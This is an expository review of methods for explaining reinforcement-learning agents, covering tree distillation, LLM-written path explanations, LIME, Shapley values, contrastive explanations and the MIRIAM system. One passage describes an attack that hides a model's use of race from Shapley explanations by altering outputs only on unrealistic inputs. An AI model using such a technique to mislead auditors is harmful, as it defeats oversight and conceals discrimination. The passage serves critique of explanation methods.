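VIPER applies to fewer models than DAgger because the original has to supply either a Q-function or the probability of each action. The weights also favour a copy that performs well over one that describes the original well. Bastani and colleagues show how far these aims can diverge, using an agent that starts in the middle of a row of positions. The best policy is to walk left and step down just before the end. A copy that always walks left agrees with this policy in all but one state and earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. The right-walking copy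 is better by the measure of loss behind VIPER, but it would be a poor explanation of an agent that walks left. Such an extreme result is unlikely because VIPER trains its trees on the original's actions, but milder cases occur with other methods of distillation. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a decision tree outperformed the *Ms. Pac-Man* agent it was meant to explain, so the two must have played differently.

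Policies with equal scores can also behave differently. Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that played a simplified *Pong* into a tree of 31 nodes, and both had perfect scores over 50 games. A program that checks every possible game then found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not lose in that case. After adding a node to correct the tree, the researchers could prove that the tree never loses, but the proof does not apply to the network.

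### From a path to a sentence

Even a good tree can be too big to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that you can always compute which rules led a VIPER tree to an action, but that people can't work through a deep tree themselves. The path of rules leading to a single action is much shorter than the whole tree, and a language model can describe it in plain prose. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this in three steps.

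The method first uses DAgger to distil each agent's policy into a decision tree. When somebody asks about an action in a given state, the system finds that state's path through the tree. It writes the tests on that path as short sentences and gives them to a language model, along with a description of the task, three sample explanations by a human expert, and the action to explain.

The main test environment is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a grid of 20 rooms. A medic can treat victims, and an engineer can clear rubble that may be hiding them. One of the sample paths contains 32 tests, most of them uninformative, such as "engineer is not in room (1, 1)". Two of the tests show that there is rubble in rooms (3, 4) and (2, 2). The expert explains that the engineer moves east because room (2, 2) contains rubble, and that it seems to be looking for rubble to remove. The expert had to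 choose one of the 32 tests and infer a purpose that doesn't appear in any of them. The language model has to do the same for each new path.

The instructions to the language model also overstate what a path is. A path contains the features that the tree tests, but the instructions describe them as the features that the agent "chooses to look at" in order to choose its action. The first version of the work, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), described the path more carefully, as rules that the agent "may have reasoned with". But in a sample conversation from that version, a user asks why the medic ignored a victim in room (2, 2), and the language model replies that the medic may not have considered the victim, because the path doesn't mention one. This doesn't follow, since one of the two trees for the underwater vehicle leaves out the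 battery in a state where a low battery is enough to make the vehicle surface.

### Agents with known intentions

To check whether the explanations were right, Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' policies themselves, so they knew what each agent intended. A *Search* agent explores every room before it helps anyone. A *Rescue* agent clears rubble and treats victims as it finds them. A *Fixed* agent follows a set route and ignores everything else.

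The language model GPT-4 explained the agents' actions under three conditions. It received the decision path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the state and action in question. A human expert marked the explanations for 20 Search and Rescue states in each combination of condition and type of situation. In "ambiguous" states, the current action fits both searching and rescuing, but the next action would differ between the two. In "short-term" states, the agent is about to reach its immediate goal.

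| What had to be right | Decision path | Sampled behaviour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, Search agent, ambiguous states | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Strategy, Rescue agent, ambiguous states | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Strategy, Fixed agent | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Specific goal, Search agent, ambiguous states | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Specific goal, Search agent, short-term states | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Next action, Rescue agent, short-term states | 40% | 75% | 65% |
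| Next action, Fixed agent | 40% | 65% | 35% |

The result for Search agents in ambiguous states is the strongest evidence for the method. Without the path, GPT-4 described a rescuing agent every time, as one would expect on a rescue mission. The same expectation produced 70% correct answers for Rescue agents when GPT-4 had no information about their behaviour, so anyone who tested only Rescue agents could have concluded that GPT-4 understood them. A better language model given only the state and action would have the same problem, because in an ambiguous state these are compatible with both strategies. The path distinguishes the strategies, because a Search agent's path mostly tests whether rooms have been explored, while a Rescue agent's path tests for rubble. Twenty states are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but the difference between 18 correct answers with the path and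 none without it is too large to be due to chance.

It was harder to name the particular room an agent was heading for. In ambiguous states, the path explanations named the correct room for only 35% of the Search agents' actions, and in short-term states they did worse than both alternatives.

The figures for the next action come from a further test, in which GPT-4 had to predict the agent's next move from the explanation GPT-4 had written. With paths, it was right for at least 80% of the states in most groups. The figure was 40% for Rescue agents in short-term states because the path contains the tests that led to the current action, such as clearing the rubble in a room, and gives little information about where the engineer will go once the rubble is gone. All 20 of these explanations had correctly identified the agent's strategy and goal, so they were right about the current action but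 a poor basis for predicting the next one.

By contrast, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the Fixed agent's next moves from sampled behaviour by picking up the north-south pattern, but it never identified the reason for the move.

These tests favour the method in two ways. The researchers wrote the policies in terms of rubble, victims and unexplored rooms, and the tree had exactly those features available. The three sample explanations also covered one agent of each type, so GPT-4 had an example of every strategy it needed to recognise. A network that had learned a fourth strategy, based on features with no names, would be a harder case, and its explanation could not be checked against a known intention.

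The language model can also get the facts of a task wrong. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, asked three language models questions such as which action is best in a state, or whether the goal can still be reached from it, and checked the replies against exact calculations. The best model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized one passed 70%, and one with a billion parameters did worse than random guessing. A model that fails such questions can explain a correct path wrongly. A model that passes them can still misexplain a policy's choice, since the policy may have chosen an action for reasons unrelated to whether it was best.

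### What readers made of the explanations

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. The participants watched an agent move, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They predicted more accurately with path explanations than with explanations from sampled behaviour, a plain list of the tests on the path, or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high, although the main text and the appendix assign these ratios to different comparisons. Explanations by a human expert led to about the same accuracy as path explanations. But only 16 pairs of answers differed in that comparison, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

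Participants also marked the statements they thought were false, but their marks had no significant relation to which statements were actually false. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier study with 40 participants, in which false content had no significant effect on which explanations people preferred. The paper also reports a trial with ten people, who tended to assume, as GPT-4 did, that the agent would rescue. A false explanation that describes a rescuing agent is therefore particularly hard to catch, because it fits what the reader already believes.

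Participants in the 2025 study, choosing between two explanations at a time, preferred the human expert's explanations to those generated from paths. They had no significant preference between path explanations and those generated from sampled behaviour, even though the latter had led to worse predictions. Some said in interviews that they had noticed an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent. The earlier study had found no preference for the human explanations, and a clear preference for paths over sampled behaviour. Because preferences varied this much between the studies, it's better to judge the explanations by how well people predict the agent.

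### Should the copy replace the original?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using copies to explain opaque models when the decisions seriously affect people's lives. A copy that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary, so a copy used as an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and a user who doesn't know which ones can't trust any of them.

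Rudin also argues that a copy can rely on different factors than the model does. Lakkaraju and Bastani's surrogate for bail decisions, for example, hid the use of race. In Rudin's own example, a copy attributes predictions of reoffending to race, although the model used age and criminal history. Rudin suggests calling such copies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and recommends using models that people can read in the first place.

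The argument from disagreement is weaker for a single decision than it seems, because a system can compare the tree's action with the original policy's before it explains anything. The system built by Zhang and colleagues does this and gives an explanation only when the two actions match. Their trees agreed with the original policies in 83% to 100% of the search-and-rescue decisions, 78% in *Pacman* and 75% in a navigation task called BabyAI. In BabyAI, about a quarter of the actions would therefore get no explanation, and these may well be the ones that puzzle people most. The comparison also doesn't address Rudin's argument from reasons, since the two trees for the underwater vehicle agree on every action and still yield different reasons.

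Replacing the original with a readable model would solve both problems. Rudin's evidence that readable models can be as accurate comes mainly from tabular data with meaningful features. For example, a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use. Some control tasks are just as simple. A tree with one test balances the pole perfectly, so it can replace the network. VIPER is designed to produce trees that can run in place of a network, and the path through the tree then shows exactly how the system chose its action.

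Trees have more trouble matching networks on harder tasks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that trees distilled from networks scored about as well as the networks on several simple tasks, but earned 5,023 points against 8,898 on a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah. Bastani and colleagues had come much closer to their own network on a similar task, with 4,014 points against 4,189, but their tree had 9,757 nodes. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, found the same trade-off between size and agreement with teams of simulated drones. Trees limited to a depth of 10 agreed with the networks 91.2% of the time. A depth of 20 raised agreement to 98.3%, with about 4,200 internal nodes for each drone. A readable tree can also be trained directly, and *Explaining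 Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) mentions one such method. When Bastani and colleagues tried an older method of this kind on the pole task, it reached only about half the maximum score.

Trees of any size also need structured inputs, named features with definite values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't work directly on images. In *Pong*, the original network received images, but VIPER's tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle, so the tree's paths used quantities that the network never received. Farooq and Iqbal's trees agreed with the networks in only 78.2% of cases when the trees used the drones' raw observations. Fifty hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 97.9%.

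Zhang and colleagues accept that no method of this kind guarantees a true account of the decision process. They argue, much as Jacovi and Goldberg do, that an explanation "only needs to be faithful enough to be useful" for its purpose and audience. People have only rough ideas of what other people, pets and robots are thinking, but can still plan around them.

This is a reasonable defence for an operator who wants to know what the vehicle will do next, and the participants' better predictions support it. It doesn't help an engineer who has to correct the policy, because an explanation can allow good predictions without giving the right reason, as happened with the Fixed agent. Readers couldn't pick out the false statements, so they can't be expected to notice when an explanation is no longer faithful enough.

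Somebody therefore has to check whether the copy is accurate enough for each purpose, as Farooq and Iqbal did. They calculated from the trees that the drones would collide in 0.3% of missions. In theory, 2.1% disagreement over 200 steps allows the networks to behave so differently that this figure guarantees nothing about their collision rate. So they ran the networks for 10,000 simulated missions and found collisions in 0.2%. The trees were good enough for estimating collisions but less accurate about how often the drones would reach all their targets, predicting 43.8% when the networks achieved 48.2%, because most of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas and few occurred close to a collision. The check was possible only because the researchers could run the networks, and those runs had already measured the collision rate directly.

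On balance, Rudin is right about anyone who controls the system and can get a readable policy that performs as well. An accident investigator, or an operator who has bought a vehicle from another company, can't replace the decision model and has to explain the one that was running. If that model accepts queries, they can also explain it without a copy. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) searches the original policy for the smallest changes to a state that would alter the policy's action, which avoids the errors that a copy introduces.

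## What do changed inputs and alternative actions show?

Changing part of the state and querying the policy again tests whether its choice depended on that part. Another test keeps the state the same, forces a different action, and follows what happens next, which gives evidence about what the original choice achieved. Either test can mislead if it creates a situation that never occurs in practice.

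### Fitting a simple model around one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME trains a surrogate, but one that only has to match the original model near a single case. They designed it for classifiers, and it applies equally to the probability that a policy takes a certain action. It has four steps:

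1. Describe the case as a list of components that are present or absent, such as the words in a text or the patches of an image.
2. Create variants by removing components at random, and query the model on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original case.
4. Fit a simple model to the answers, usually a weighted sum of a few components. Its weights are the explanation.

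In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the original model, x is the case being explained, z is a variant and z′ is the variant's list of present and absent components. The weight πₓ(z) falls as z gets further from x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity and may rule out any g with more than a set number of components.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. For one message, the words with the most weight included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. This problem was not apparent from the accuracy figure.

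A weighted sum does less well when conditions work together. Suppose an underwater vehicle surfaces only if its battery is low and its last position fix is old, and both are true now. Each condition can stay as it is or return to normal, which gives four variants, and the vehicle surfaces in only one of them. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each condition a weight of 0.5 and adds a constant of −0.25. It predicts 0.75 for the actual state, where the right answer is 1. As LIME's definition of "close" narrows, so that the closest variants count for more, both weights rise towards 1, even though the vehicle's rule hasn't changed.

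Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation g may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the case. They suggest measuring how well g matches the model's outputs on the variants and showing the user the result.

### Dividing the credit

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Suppose a parliament of 100 members has two parties with 49 seats each and a third with 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, but no party can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit, including the party with 2 seats.

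To explain a decision, the features of the state take the place of the parties. Let v(C) be the probability of the action when only the features in the set C are known, and let n be the number of features. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i. The second bracket is the difference that feature i makes when it joins C. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The formula therefore reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference that i makes.

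For the vehicle, we set any unknown feature to its normal value. If the low battery comes first, the probability of surfacing stays at 0, and the old fix then raises it to 1. In the other order, the old fix leaves the probability at 0 and the low battery raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ of the credit.

Suppose that a second vehicle surfaces if its battery is low *or* its fix is old, and both are true. Whichever condition is added first accounts for the whole change in the decision and the other adds nothing, so each again gets half the credit. Charging the battery would have kept the first vehicle underwater, but the second would still have surfaced because its fix was old. An operator who sees only the equal split can't tell which rule the vehicle follows.

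The equal split also depends on what "unknown" means. Many methods average over recorded states instead of using a normal value. Suppose the battery is low in 20% of the first vehicle's states and the fix is old in 50%, independently of each other. The vehicle then surfaces in 10% of states. Revealing the low battery first raises the probability of surfacing from 0.1 to 0.5, and revealing it second raises it from 0.2 to 1. The battery's credit is the average of the two increases, 0.6, and the same calculation gives the old fix 0.3. The low battery gets twice the credit because it is rarer, even though the rule treats both conditions alike.

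Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions. For instance, the credits must add up to the total change, and a feature that never makes a difference must get no credit. The conditions determine how to divide the credit only after someone has chosen v.

### What a decision in a sequence gets credit for

Researchers have often applied SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, to agents that learned from rewards. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, objected that this earlier work had not established what the Shapley values mean. An agent's action leads to further actions, so there are several things to explain. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish the agent's behaviour, its expected return (the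 total reward it can expect), and a prediction of that return.

In their example, a car follows road signs that show the direction and distance of its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows a distance of ten miles. The car turns right, although the left route is just as short. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows two miles, and a wrong turn would take the car off the map. Each action loses 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second.

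| Credit for | Direction, first junction | Distance, first junction | Direction, second junction | Distance, second junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of turn | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected return | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the choice of turn, a car that can't read the sign turns each way half the time, as the real car does on average. The sign raises the probability of the actual turn from 0.5 to 1, and the sign's two features share that increase of 0.5.

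To measure how features affect the expected return, the method hides them at one junction and lets the car act normally everywhere else. At the first junction, guessing doesn't lower the expected return because both routes are equally long. At the second, half the guesses lead off the map, and the expected return falls from 9 to 4.

The predicted return is an observer's estimate. An observer who knows nothing about the car's position would estimate 8.5. The first sign lowers this to 8 because it shows that the car is still far away, so the sign's features get negative credit even though the car read the sign correctly.

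An engineer who wants to know why the car turned right needs the first row, while a road authority deciding which sign to repair first needs the second. Applying Shapley values to an agent's value estimate gives the third row, which is easy to mistake for the second. Beechey and colleagues examined a noughts and crosses position in which an agent had to block its opponent or lose. The opponent's two marks contributed most to the agent's expected return, but all nine squares got zero credit for the value estimate, because perfect play always ends in a draw and the estimate never changes.

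A feature's contribution to the expected return can also be negative. In a simulated taxi task, knowing the passenger's destination reduced performance before pickup, because a driver who knows only the destination tends to head straight there. The real agent always has both locations, so the result measures the value of the information under an artificial policy that averages over whatever is hidden, which is not how the agent makes decisions.

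Exact calculation soon becomes impossible because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, reaching about 69 billion with 36 features. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one neural network to estimate v and another to estimate the credits. In a code-breaking game with eight features and 53 states, the mean squared errors against exact values fell below 0.01. Training also converged reliably in a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. But nobody can calculate the exact values for that version, and a low training error shows only that the second network's estimates are consistent with the first's. They leave tests with users to later work.

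### Forcing the alternative

The direct way to answer a contrastive question, "Why P rather than Q?", is to force Q, let a simulator or planner continue, and compare the results.

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes a system that turns a user's question about an automated planner's plan into a constraint, adds the constraint to the planning problem, and has the same planner solve the new problem. The user compares the two plans and can add more constraints. In the user study, participants asked 75 questions about why the plan included a certain action and 35 about why it used one action in a certain state instead of another.

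In one example, two robots work in a warehouse with six shelves arranged in a ring. One robot, Jerry, takes a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 via shelves 4 and 5, with travel times of 5, 1 and 3, or 9 in total. Suppose the user asks why Jerry goes from shelf 4 to shelf 5. If the system forbids that move, Jerry can go the other way, via shelves 2 and 1, with travel times of 8, 4 and 4, or 16 in total. The answer is that avoiding the move would add 7 to the travel time. The planner might instead give the pallet to the other robot, so the system has to compare whole plans.

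The new plan is sometimes better, since planners don't always find the best plan. The user has then found a weakness in the original plan. The paper acknowledges that even when the new plan is worse, comparing the two can't directly answer questions about the planning process, because the method works with any planner.

When a policy chooses one action at a time, the duration of the alternative also matters. If a simulator forces the underwater vehicle to stay down for one second, the vehicle may surface in the next second, and the comparison will show almost no difference. Answering "Why didn't you stay down for another hour?" requires a longer intervention.

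A comparison between actions comes closest to the agent's reason when it uses the same measure the agent used to choose. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, explain a program that schedules nurses by keeping penalties for broken rules as low as possible. Scheduling one nurse for a night shift that needs three adds a penalty of 7 points, and giving a nurse two separate days off instead of consecutive ones adds 3. To answer a question, the system works out what would have happened if the program had decided otherwise and reports the undesirable events that follow, using the same penalties the program uses to choose between schedules. If swapping two shifts adds no penalty, the correct answer is that the choice was arbitrary.

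### What users made of contrastive answers

*Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) presents explanations for a robot crossing a grid. The robot moves as intended nine times out of ten and otherwise stays in place. From one square, moving east leaves an expected distance of about 5.7 squares, and moving south about 9.7. The difference of 4 makes this a "critical" state, where the choice matters. The system can explain that the robot moves east "because it leads to the shortest route". It can also cite flexibility, which it measures by counting the important choices that remain open along each route.

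Chen and colleagues showed 100 people three maps with seven types of explanation each, and asked how well they understood each explanation and how far they trusted it to be correct. Giving the shortest route as the reason for a move increased both ratings compared with only stating the move. Giving flexibility as the reason increased understanding but had little effect on trust. Showing only the critical states saved reading time but lowered understanding, and people preferred the full list of moves by 58% to 26%. Combining all three ideas did not increase understanding as they had predicted, although they write in their summary that contrastive explanations increase understanding overall.

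These ratings measure plausibility. The same paper mentions that a robot might choose a route to avoid pedestrians rather than to save distance. If the safest route was also the shortest, the explanation "because it leads to the shortest route" would be false, but participants would have had no reason to rate it lower.

People may also want to know what an action makes possible, which they can't learn from a difference in distance. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes software that explains an action by naming the later action it enables. In a study with 90 participants, these explanations led to better results than two alternatives on measures that included how well participants predicted the agent's actions.

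### Choosing the right tool for a question

A user may not know whether a question calls for feature credits or a simulated alternative. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to send each question to one of three kinds of tool. The first calculates approximate Shapley values, the second simulates the expected rewards and breaks them down by purpose and time, and the third simulates an alternative. Another language model then describes the resulting charts.

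The alternatives can be more general than a single action. A user can ask what would happen if a pump ran at 2.5 volts for a certain period, or if the controller behaved more "conservatively", which the system translates into smoother voltage changes. A user can also propose a different controller, such as one that only switches the pumps on and off. One language model writes the program for this controller, and two others check and debug it.

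Kim and colleagues tested the system on one trained agent, which controls two pumps to keep the water in four simulated tanks at the right levels. With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right kind of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions when its instructions included examples, and for 96.6% without them. With the smallest model they tried, the figures were 88.7% and 85.0%.

In one sample answer, the user proposes that the pumps do the opposite, because the water in one tank had briefly moved away from its target. The simulation shows that this would have helped that tank but made the same problem worse in another. This result is useful to an engineer, and no list of feature credits would have revealed it. The percentages measure only whether the system picked a suitable tool, and Kim and colleagues judged the explanations from examples. The system is also not fully model-agnostic, since it needs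 a simulator and the agent's policy network, and its Shapley tool works through the network layer by layer.

### Inputs that never occur

LIME and many Shapley methods query the model on mixtures of real and substituted values. Like the noise in *ORCAID*, these mixtures can describe states that never occur, such as a road sign that points right and shows a distance of two miles. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations (2022)* gives the example of an image classifier that tends to output "dog" when many pixels are black. If an explanation method blacks out pixels to hide them, its explanation for a picture of a dog partly describes how the classifier responds to black pixels.

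A developer can exploit this weakness. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values (2023)* describes an attack on models that rely entirely on a sensitive feature such as race. The attack changes the model's outputs only for inputs unlike any real data, so the model still discriminates in every real case, but its Shapley values attribute none of its output to race.

The usual remedy is to fill in hidden features only with values that occur together with the known ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold (2020)* offers two ways to do this. One model can learn to fill in realistic values, or a different model can learn v directly. Beechey and colleagues also prefer this approach because they consider a policy's response to an undefined state uninterpretable.

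The remedy has a drawback, which they acknowledge: a feature that the policy never uses can get credit because it correlates with one the policy does use. The error can be serious, as the vehicle whose network reacts to the clock shows. Suppose that in its log, forty minutes since launch always coincides with an approaching survey, and that both are true in 10% of states. If the method gives hidden features only values recorded together with the known ones, the survey and the clock get 0.45 each. If it substitutes values freely, the clock gets 0.9 and the survey nothing, which is correct. Free substitution gets this right because it tests the network on a postponed survey, which is missing from the log but possible.

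So a method that excludes everything unrecorded also excludes the test that would expose the false explanation. For a dependence claim, it's better to exclude only what is physically impossible, which requires knowing the vehicle as well as its data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that substitutes values freely within the region the data cover. This would block the attack on race, but a region drawn tightly around the vehicle's log would still exclude the postponed survey.

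### Simulators that differ from the world

Forced actions depend on a simulator or a planner's model, and these can be wrong. One simple safeguard is to check how large an error would change the answer. In the warehouse comparison, Jerry's route has an advantage of 7, so the answer holds unless the model underestimates the time on that route, relative to the other, by at least that much. An advantage of 0.5 would deserve much less confidence. Where logs exist, an engineer can also replay recorded actions in the simulator and compare the results with what happened, although this doesn't test untried alternatives.

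A more accurate simulator doesn't always give a more faithful explanation. Suppose the aisle between shelves 4 and 5 was blocked that morning, but the planner's map still gave it a travel time of 1. A perfect simulation would show that the long way round was quicker, so it wouldn't explain Jerry's route. The planner chose the route because its map was out of date, and only a comparison that uses the same map can show that.

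## How is an expert's spoken account turned into an explanation system?

An expert's commentary requires no simulator or queries to the policy. MIRIAM, the chat program that answered the operator's question about the upward spiral, uses such a commentary. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University built MIRIAM with SeeByte, which makes software for underwater vehicles.

MIRIAM runs beside SeeTrack, a SeeByte program that shows the vehicles on a chart, and takes its data from Neptune, the SeeByte software that makes the vehicles' decisions. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) explains that the operator of a Neptune mission sets objectives, such as an area to survey or a suspected mine to revisit, and Neptune proposes a track for each vehicle. During the mission, a vehicle may leave its track and take on a different objective, for instance because the current has changed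 or a sensor has found something new. So when a vehicle leaves its track, the operator can't tell from the chart whether something has gone wrong.

### From commentary to tree

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, call their technique the "speak-aloud" method. It turns a commentary into answers in five steps:

1. An expert watches videos of missions in SeeTrack and explains aloud why the vehicles behave as they do.
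2. The researchers arrange the expert's reasons in a decision tree. A surrogate tree leads from a state to an action, but this tree starts with an event as an operator would describe it, such as "the vehicle is spiralling up", and branches into possible reasons. The reasons become more detailed further down. Near the top, the vehicle is doing a GPS fix. At the end of that branch, it is doing a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the quality of the data.
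3. During a mission, MIRIAM repeatedly requests mission and vehicle data from Neptune and stores them in a database.
4. When the operator asks a question, MIRIAM finds the event in the tree and checks the possible reasons against the mission's current status and history. It gives each reason a confidence value based on the information available at that point.
5. MIRIAM puts the reasons into sentence templates and labels each one. Confidence is high above 80%, medium from 40% to 80%, and low below 40%.

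Chiyah Garcia and colleagues chose templates because their customers, who include the military and energy companies, prefer consistent wording. Their paper, *Explain Yourself*, also mentions that early users suggested phrases such as "it is likely" might reduce their confidence in the system.

The researchers agreed the thresholds of 80% and 40% with the expert. Neither paper gives a formula for the percentages or reports how often high-confidence answers were right. "High confidence" therefore means that the expert's tree and the available data strongly favour one reason, not that such answers are right more than 80% of the time. Anyone with a record of the true reasons could count how often they are right.

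### Why is it spiralling up?

When the operator first asks about the upward spiral, a GPS fix and a move to the safe depth both fit the data, so MIRIAM gives both reasons with medium confidence. The only new fact in the printed conversation before the operator asks again is that the vehicle has reached the survey area, Survey0. The expert's account links GPS fixes to the start of a survey, so the vehicle's position now favours a fix. MIRIAM drops the safe depth as a reason and gives the GPS fix with high confidence.

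MIRIAM has inferred the vehicle's reason from the circumstances, much as an experienced colleague in the control room would. The vehicle never reported it. The inference is sensible, but MIRIAM would make the same inference about a vehicle whose network reacts to the time since launch, if that vehicle also began to rise just before the survey. The new data raise confidence in one of the expert's reasons over another, but they can't add a reason the expert never mentioned.

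The confidence label can also cover more than the data support. In *Explain Yourself*, the operator asks separately why the vehicle is doing a GPS fix, and MIRIAM gives a reason about data quality with only medium confidence. In *Explainable Autonomy*, a single sentence gives both the fix and its purpose, with high confidence. Data from the vehicle could confirm that it took a fix, but position data could not confirm the purpose, which comes from the expert.

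### Why isn't it doing a GPS fix?

MIRIAM answers the operator's question about the missing GPS fix by finding something that prevents one. Its tree contains a constraint against fixes during this transit, and the mission data show that the vehicle is in transit, with about 15 minutes to go. MIRIAM therefore gives the constraint as the reason, with high confidence.

This answer is useful because it explains that a worrying absence of fixes is normal procedure. Its accuracy depends heavily on the exact scope of the expert's rule. Gavriilidis and colleagues, who worked with the same company's software four years later, give the example of a vehicle that interrupts a transit to surface for a fix. A ban on fixes in transit therefore can't apply to every vehicle and mission. If the ban depends on a setting, the tree has to check that setting. An expert who had watched only missions with the ban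 might describe it as a general rule, and MIRIAM would then give a false answer with high confidence about a mission without the ban.

### What "agnostic" covers

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues call the method agnostic to the type of autonomy because the expert explains what happens in a mission rather than how the software works. If SeeByte replaced Neptune's decision-making with a neural network, the expert could watch new videos and the researchers could build a new tree in the same way. The researchers write that the method could describe complex deep learning models as well as rules, and cite work that used human rationales to explain game-playing agents.

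The software that delivers the explanations is less general than the method. Robb and colleagues note that MIRIAM can work with different makes of underwater vehicle, and with surface vehicles and aircraft, as long as they run Neptune. Moving from simulated to real vehicles also caused problems. In MIRIAM's first trial with a real vehicle, in a Scottish sea loch, the vehicle's messages had a different format from the simulator's, which affected the GPS position that MIRIAM received. MIRIAM's code also assumed that vehicles were always within reach of WiFi, which underwater vehicles are not. Even if a tree contains the right reasons, it can give a wrong answer when the data used to choose between them are wrong.

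The method is also limited by its reliance on an expert. Chiyah Garcia's seminar slides, *Explainable Autonomy through Natural Language* (2019), list three disadvantages: the method requires manual work, it is hard to scale up, and systems based on machine learning "may prove hard for an expert to explain". The third weakens the claim about deep learning. The method is agnostic in the sense that an expert can comment on a video of any vehicle and a tree will always result, but the tree may be wrong if the expert has misunderstood the vehicle.

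### Experts who think like operators

In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues predict that the explanations will fit the operator's mental model of what the vehicle does and how it works, because the expert belongs to the same group as MIRIAM's users. Both know what a safe depth is and why a survey needs a good position, so the expert gives reasons in terms that operators already use. The researchers contrast this with robots that help in the home, where the users and the planning experts may have very different ideas of the system.

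The prediction is reasonable, but it is about plausibility. A shared background helps an operator understand and accept a reason, whether or not the reason is true. The expert and the operators may also share mistakes. If they all believe that vehicles surface before a survey only to take a fix, an explanation that repeats this belief will seem obviously right to them. An outsider's account would be harder to follow but might raise doubts. The later study of MIRIAM's explanations used one expert's tree throughout, so it did not test whether a shared background makes a difference.

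### How many reasons, and how much detail?

In that study, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues asked what form the explanations should take, and adopted two terms from research by Todd Kulesza and colleagues on song recommendations. *Soundness* is the level of detail in a reason. Answers with high soundness come from the ends of the tree's branches, and those with low soundness come from its top layer. *Completeness* is the number of reasons. Answers with high completeness list every reason that fits, while those with low completeness give only the reason with the highest confidence, using an order recommended by the expert to break ties.

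The terms "soundness" and "completeness" can mislead, because neither measures whether an explanation is true. A detailed account of the wrong reason has high soundness in this sense. *Explain Yourself*, from the same group a few months earlier, used the terms differently. There, completeness meant giving all the information even when it was uncertain, and soundness meant giving only statements with very high confidence.

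The 21 participants worked with software for underwater vehicles, as operators, developers or engineers. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues divided them into three groups of seven. Everyone watched the same three mission videos in the same order, with a chat running alongside, and only the form of MIRIAM's answers differed between the groups. The researchers left out the combination of one reason and little detail because they thought it would omit too much to be useful. After each video, participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7, including statements about whether the explanations had increased their understanding of how the vehicles work and what the vehicles were doing.

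| | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer about the upward spiral | GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data, or transit to the safe depth of 5 m | GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data | GPS fix, or transit to the safe depth |
| Understanding of how the vehicles work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
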